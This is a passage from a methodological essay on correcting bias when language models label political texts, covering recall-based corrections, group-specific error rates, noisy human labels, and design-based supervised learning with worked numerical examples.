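Accuracy limits how far labelling errors can shift the measured lean. If 84 percent of the labels are right, the measured left share can be off by at most 16 percentage points and the score by at most 0.32. But this limit applies only to the collection as a whole. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95 percent accuracy can badly bias an analysis if its errors are related to the variables under study. At that accuracy, if one newspaper supplied 5 percent of the texts, every label for that newspaper could be wrong.

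### Correcting the score

Solving the first equation for $L$ gives a correction:

$$L = \frac{L_{\text{obs}} - (1 - r)}{l + r - 1}$$

In the second example, (0.64 − 0.25) / 0.65 = 0.60, which is the true share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Researchers who study class shares call it the "adjusted count", as in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021). It is still uncommon in research where it would matter. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviewed communication research that used classifiers and found that scholars largely ignored misclassification bias.

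The formula uses recall because recall, unlike precision, can stay the same when the mix of texts changes. The classifier in the second example has a precision of 0.84 for "left" when 60 percent of the texts are left-wing, but only 0.61 when 30 percent are. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased under such a change, as long as the classifier's errors depend only on a text's true label.

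The correction becomes unreliable when $l + r - 1$ is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the numerator. When $l + r - 1$ is zero, the classifier labels left-wing and right-wing texts "left" equally often, so its output contains no information about $L$. The correction can also produce an impossible share. A classifier with a recall of 0.75 on the right should label about 25 percent of a wholly right-wing outlet's articles "left". If by chance it labels only 22 percent "left", the corrected left share is −5 percent.

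A more common difficulty is that researchers estimate recall from a small test set. If $m_l$ and $m_r$ are the numbers of left-wing and right-wing test texts and the collection itself is very large, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(l+r-1)^2}\left[\frac{L^2\, l(1-l)}{m_l} + \frac{(1-L)^2\, r(1-r)}{m_r}\right]$$

With 50 test texts on each side, the 95 percent confidence interval for the corrected score runs from about −0.41 to 0.01. It includes zero, so researchers could not tell which way the collection leans even with millions of machine-labelled texts. With 500 test texts on each side, the interval runs from −0.27 to −0.13. Faulborn and colleagues' study of chatbot answers estimated the classifier's recall for "disagree" from just 39 test answers.

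*AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models' answers, applies the correction. It randomly resamples both the human-labelled test answers and the models' answers, so its confidence intervals include the uncertainty in the classifier's error rates.

Adding a neutral category replaces the two recall figures with a table of nine entries, like the misclassification matrix for manifesto coders, and a large neutral group can produce most of the false labels. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 documents are left-wing, 40 are right-wing and 920 are neutral. A classifier finds 59 percent of the left-wing documents and 75 percent of the right-wing ones, as the one by Ceron and colleagues did on news. If it also labels 4 percent of the neutral documents "left" and 1 percent "right", the totals are about 60 left-wing and 39 right-wing documents, although the true numbers are equal. Correcting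 for wrong labels cannot recover answers that a study discards, so those need separate treatment.

### When recall differs between the groups

Most studies compare several newspapers or AI systems. If recall is the same for all of them, the shift $r - l$ cancels out and every difference shrinks by the same factor. Their order stays correct, though small differences become harder to detect. If recall varies between them, the comparison can be badly wrong.

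Suppose chatbots A and B each give 60 percent left-wing answers and 40 percent right-wing answers. The classifier correctly labels 90 percent of the left-wing answers from both. It correctly labels 90 percent of A's right-wing answers but only 75 percent of B's, because B hedges them more. The measured scores are −0.16 for A and −0.28 for B. If a researcher measured recall only on A's answers and applied the same correction to both chatbots, the scores would become −0.20 and −0.35, and the false difference between them would grow from 0.12 to 0.15.

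*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real, though not political, data. Mistral Large judged whether two other language models had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with the equivalent of $l + r - 1$ at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

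Fiedler advises reporting this figure for each model, along with the difference between models and a confidence interval. That would have revealed the problem with the biology comparison in advance. This check can miss such problems, though. On mathematics questions, the judge's error rates did not differ clearly between the two models, yet the shared correction again indicated, with high confidence, a difference where there was practically none.

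For political text, a researcher should therefore measure recall separately for each AI system, topic or source in the comparison. Even these categories may be too broad. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that language models labelling online conversations tended to mark escalation wherever one person addressed another as "you". Checking agreement with human labels did not reveal this pattern, and correcting for measured error rates did not remove it, because the errors depended on a message's position in the conversation.

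### When the test labels are wrong

Errors in the test set's labels make measured recall wrong. For example, a perfect classifier might be tested on 100 posts, 60 left-wing and 40 right-wing. The annotators miss the irony in eight of the right-wing posts and label them "left". Measured against their labels, the classifier finds only 60 of 68 left-wing posts, a recall of 0.88, and all 32 right-wing ones. Correcting the left share for this recall gives 0.60 / 0.88 = 0.68, which moves the score from its true value of −0.20 to −0.36.

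The correction has estimated what the annotators would have said about the whole collection. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the general formula for this kind of bias. If annotators misread a share $a$ of right-wing texts and a share $b$ of left-wing ones, the left share they report is off by

$$a(1-L) - bL$$

Here that is 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, no matter how many posts they label. Researchers can also correct for annotators' errors, but only if they know $a$ and $b$. To find these, they need a better standard than the annotators' labels, such as what the people who wrote the posts say they meant.

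### How often machine labels change a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues measured how much such errors affect research conclusions. "Hacking" means reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model or prompt, whether by accident or on purpose. They collected 13 million labels from 18 language models on 37 tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and once with each set of machine labels, and counted a machine-label result as wrong if it differed from the human-label result in statistical significance or direction.

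GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26 percent of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32 percent of cases and reversed it in 4 percent. The headline risk of 31 percent is the average of the error rates for these two kinds of case, so it equals the share of wrong conclusions only if both kinds are equally common. The smallest models had a risk of about 50 percent, hardly better than the 53 percent from random labels.

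If recall had been the same in both groups, the models would mostly have missed real differences and seldom found differences that did not exist. The 26 percent figure therefore suggests that recall often differed between groups.

These are the risks for the political tasks:

| Task | Gemma 3, 1B | Llama 3.1, 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology of news articles | 59% | 47% | 49% |
| Ideology of tweets | 66% | 39% | 30% |
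| Economic ideology, British manifestos | 35% | 7% | 14% |
| Social ideology, British manifestos | 29% | 21% | 30% |
| Stance in tweets | 55% | 22% | 25% |
| Stance on climate change | 46% | 30% | 23% |

The news articles come from the collection by Baly and colleagues, in which nearly every article is labelled with its outlet's rating, so some of the "wrong" conclusions may come from models that judged the article correctly. The manifesto sentences, which people had read and rated, gave much better results on economic policy.

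A high F1 score did not ensure a low risk. The risk was 16 percent for a task with a weighted F1 of 0.96, and 50 percent for another with a weighted F1 of 0.93. Agreement among the human annotators did not predict the risk either. Results close to the usual significance threshold were the least reliable, with error rates near 70 percent.

A dishonest researcher could easily get a false result by choosing a model and prompt that produce it. For 94 percent of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains that the estimate depends on which language model did the labelling because each model has its own pattern of errors.

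There are reasons for some caution about the exact percentages. About half the hypotheses came from splitting the texts automatically, for instance by keyword or length, and political scientists might test larger or more meaningful differences. Baumann and colleagues also treated the human labels as free of error. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better, although gains from larger models were already diminishing.

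### Correcting machine labels with a random sample

Design-based supervised learning avoids the assumption that recall is the same everywhere. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, have a model label every text and experts label a random sample. For text $i$, let $g_i$ be the prediction of the expert's label from the machine label and other information, $Y_i$ the expert's label (1 for left, 0 for right), and $\pi_i$ the known probability of choosing the text for the sample. $R_i$ is 1 if the experts labelled it and 0 otherwise. The method replaces each label with

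$$\tilde{Y}_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - g_i)$$

If 6,000 of 10,000 texts are left-wing and the classifier has recall of 0.90 for left-wing texts and 0.75 for right-wing texts, it labels 6,400 "left". Experts label a random 500, so $\pi$ is 0.05 and each sampled text stands for 20. For simplicity, $g_i$ is the machine label here. In a typical sample, the experts change 50 labels from left to right and 30 from right to left, a net change of −20. Multiplying by 20 gives −400, and adding this to 6,400 gives the correct count of 6,000.

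Individual values look absurd. A text that the machine labels left and the expert labels right gets 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. Only their average, or a regression that uses them, is meaningful, so the method can't identify which unsampled texts the machine mislabelled.

The machine labels still save work. Without them, experts in this example would need to label about 760 texts instead of 500 to get the same precision, or about 890 if $g_i$ is a fitted prediction. Better machine labels save more work, but poor ones do not bias the result.

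Egami and colleagues found in a simulation that when labels were 90 percent accurate, uncorrected 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value 40 percent of the time. On a real misinformation dataset, where a language model labelled texts with 78 percent accuracy, the estimated share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points. Correcting the estimate with 100 expert labels removed almost all of this bias. The corrected estimate had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for an estimate based on the expert labels alone.

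Researchers have to sample texts at random, giving each a known, nonzero probability of selection. They may sample a small newspaper more heavily, because dividing by the selection probability $\pi_i$ compensates, but they can't have experts check only the texts the machine labelled with low confidence.

### What the remedies cost

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 combinations of remedies. Adding human labels to the machine labels without a statistical correction left the false positive rate at 30 to 38 percent. Using 100 human labels and no machine labels lowered it to about 10 percent. Design-based supervised learning, a statistical correction, also reduced it greatly, and a related correction, confidence-driven inference, reached the intended 5 percent. But the two corrections raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with combining human and machine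 labels without correction.

Much of that loss of sensitivity is unavoidable. With 50 expert labels for each of two newspapers, a difference in left share must reach about 19 percentage points to be statistically significant. The uncorrected analysis seems more sensitive only because it treats thousands of faulty labels as certain.

With 1,000 human labels and no machine labels, the overall risk fell to about 20 percent, the best average result of any method. This seems at odds with the finding by Egami and colleagues that machine labels add precision. Small samples may be part of the reason, since the correction sometimes failed to run and Baumann and colleagues had to change its settings. Using human labels to choose the best model for each task lowered the risk by only about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o, and better prompts made little difference.

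All these methods assume that the expert labels are right. If experts misread a fifth of the right-wing texts, design-based supervised learning will reproduce their mistake. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, apply the formula twice to reduce the problem. Two coders label a random sample, and an adjudicator reviews a random part of it. The method assumes that the adjudicator is right and uses those decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the machine's. In their tests, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 percent compared with using the adjudicated labels alone.

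*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect sets of labels instead of relying on a trusted labeller. It assumes that the labellers' errors are unrelated among texts with the same true label and the same recorded information. Two language models that mislabel the same conservative jokes would violate that assumption, unless the recorded information identified the jokes.
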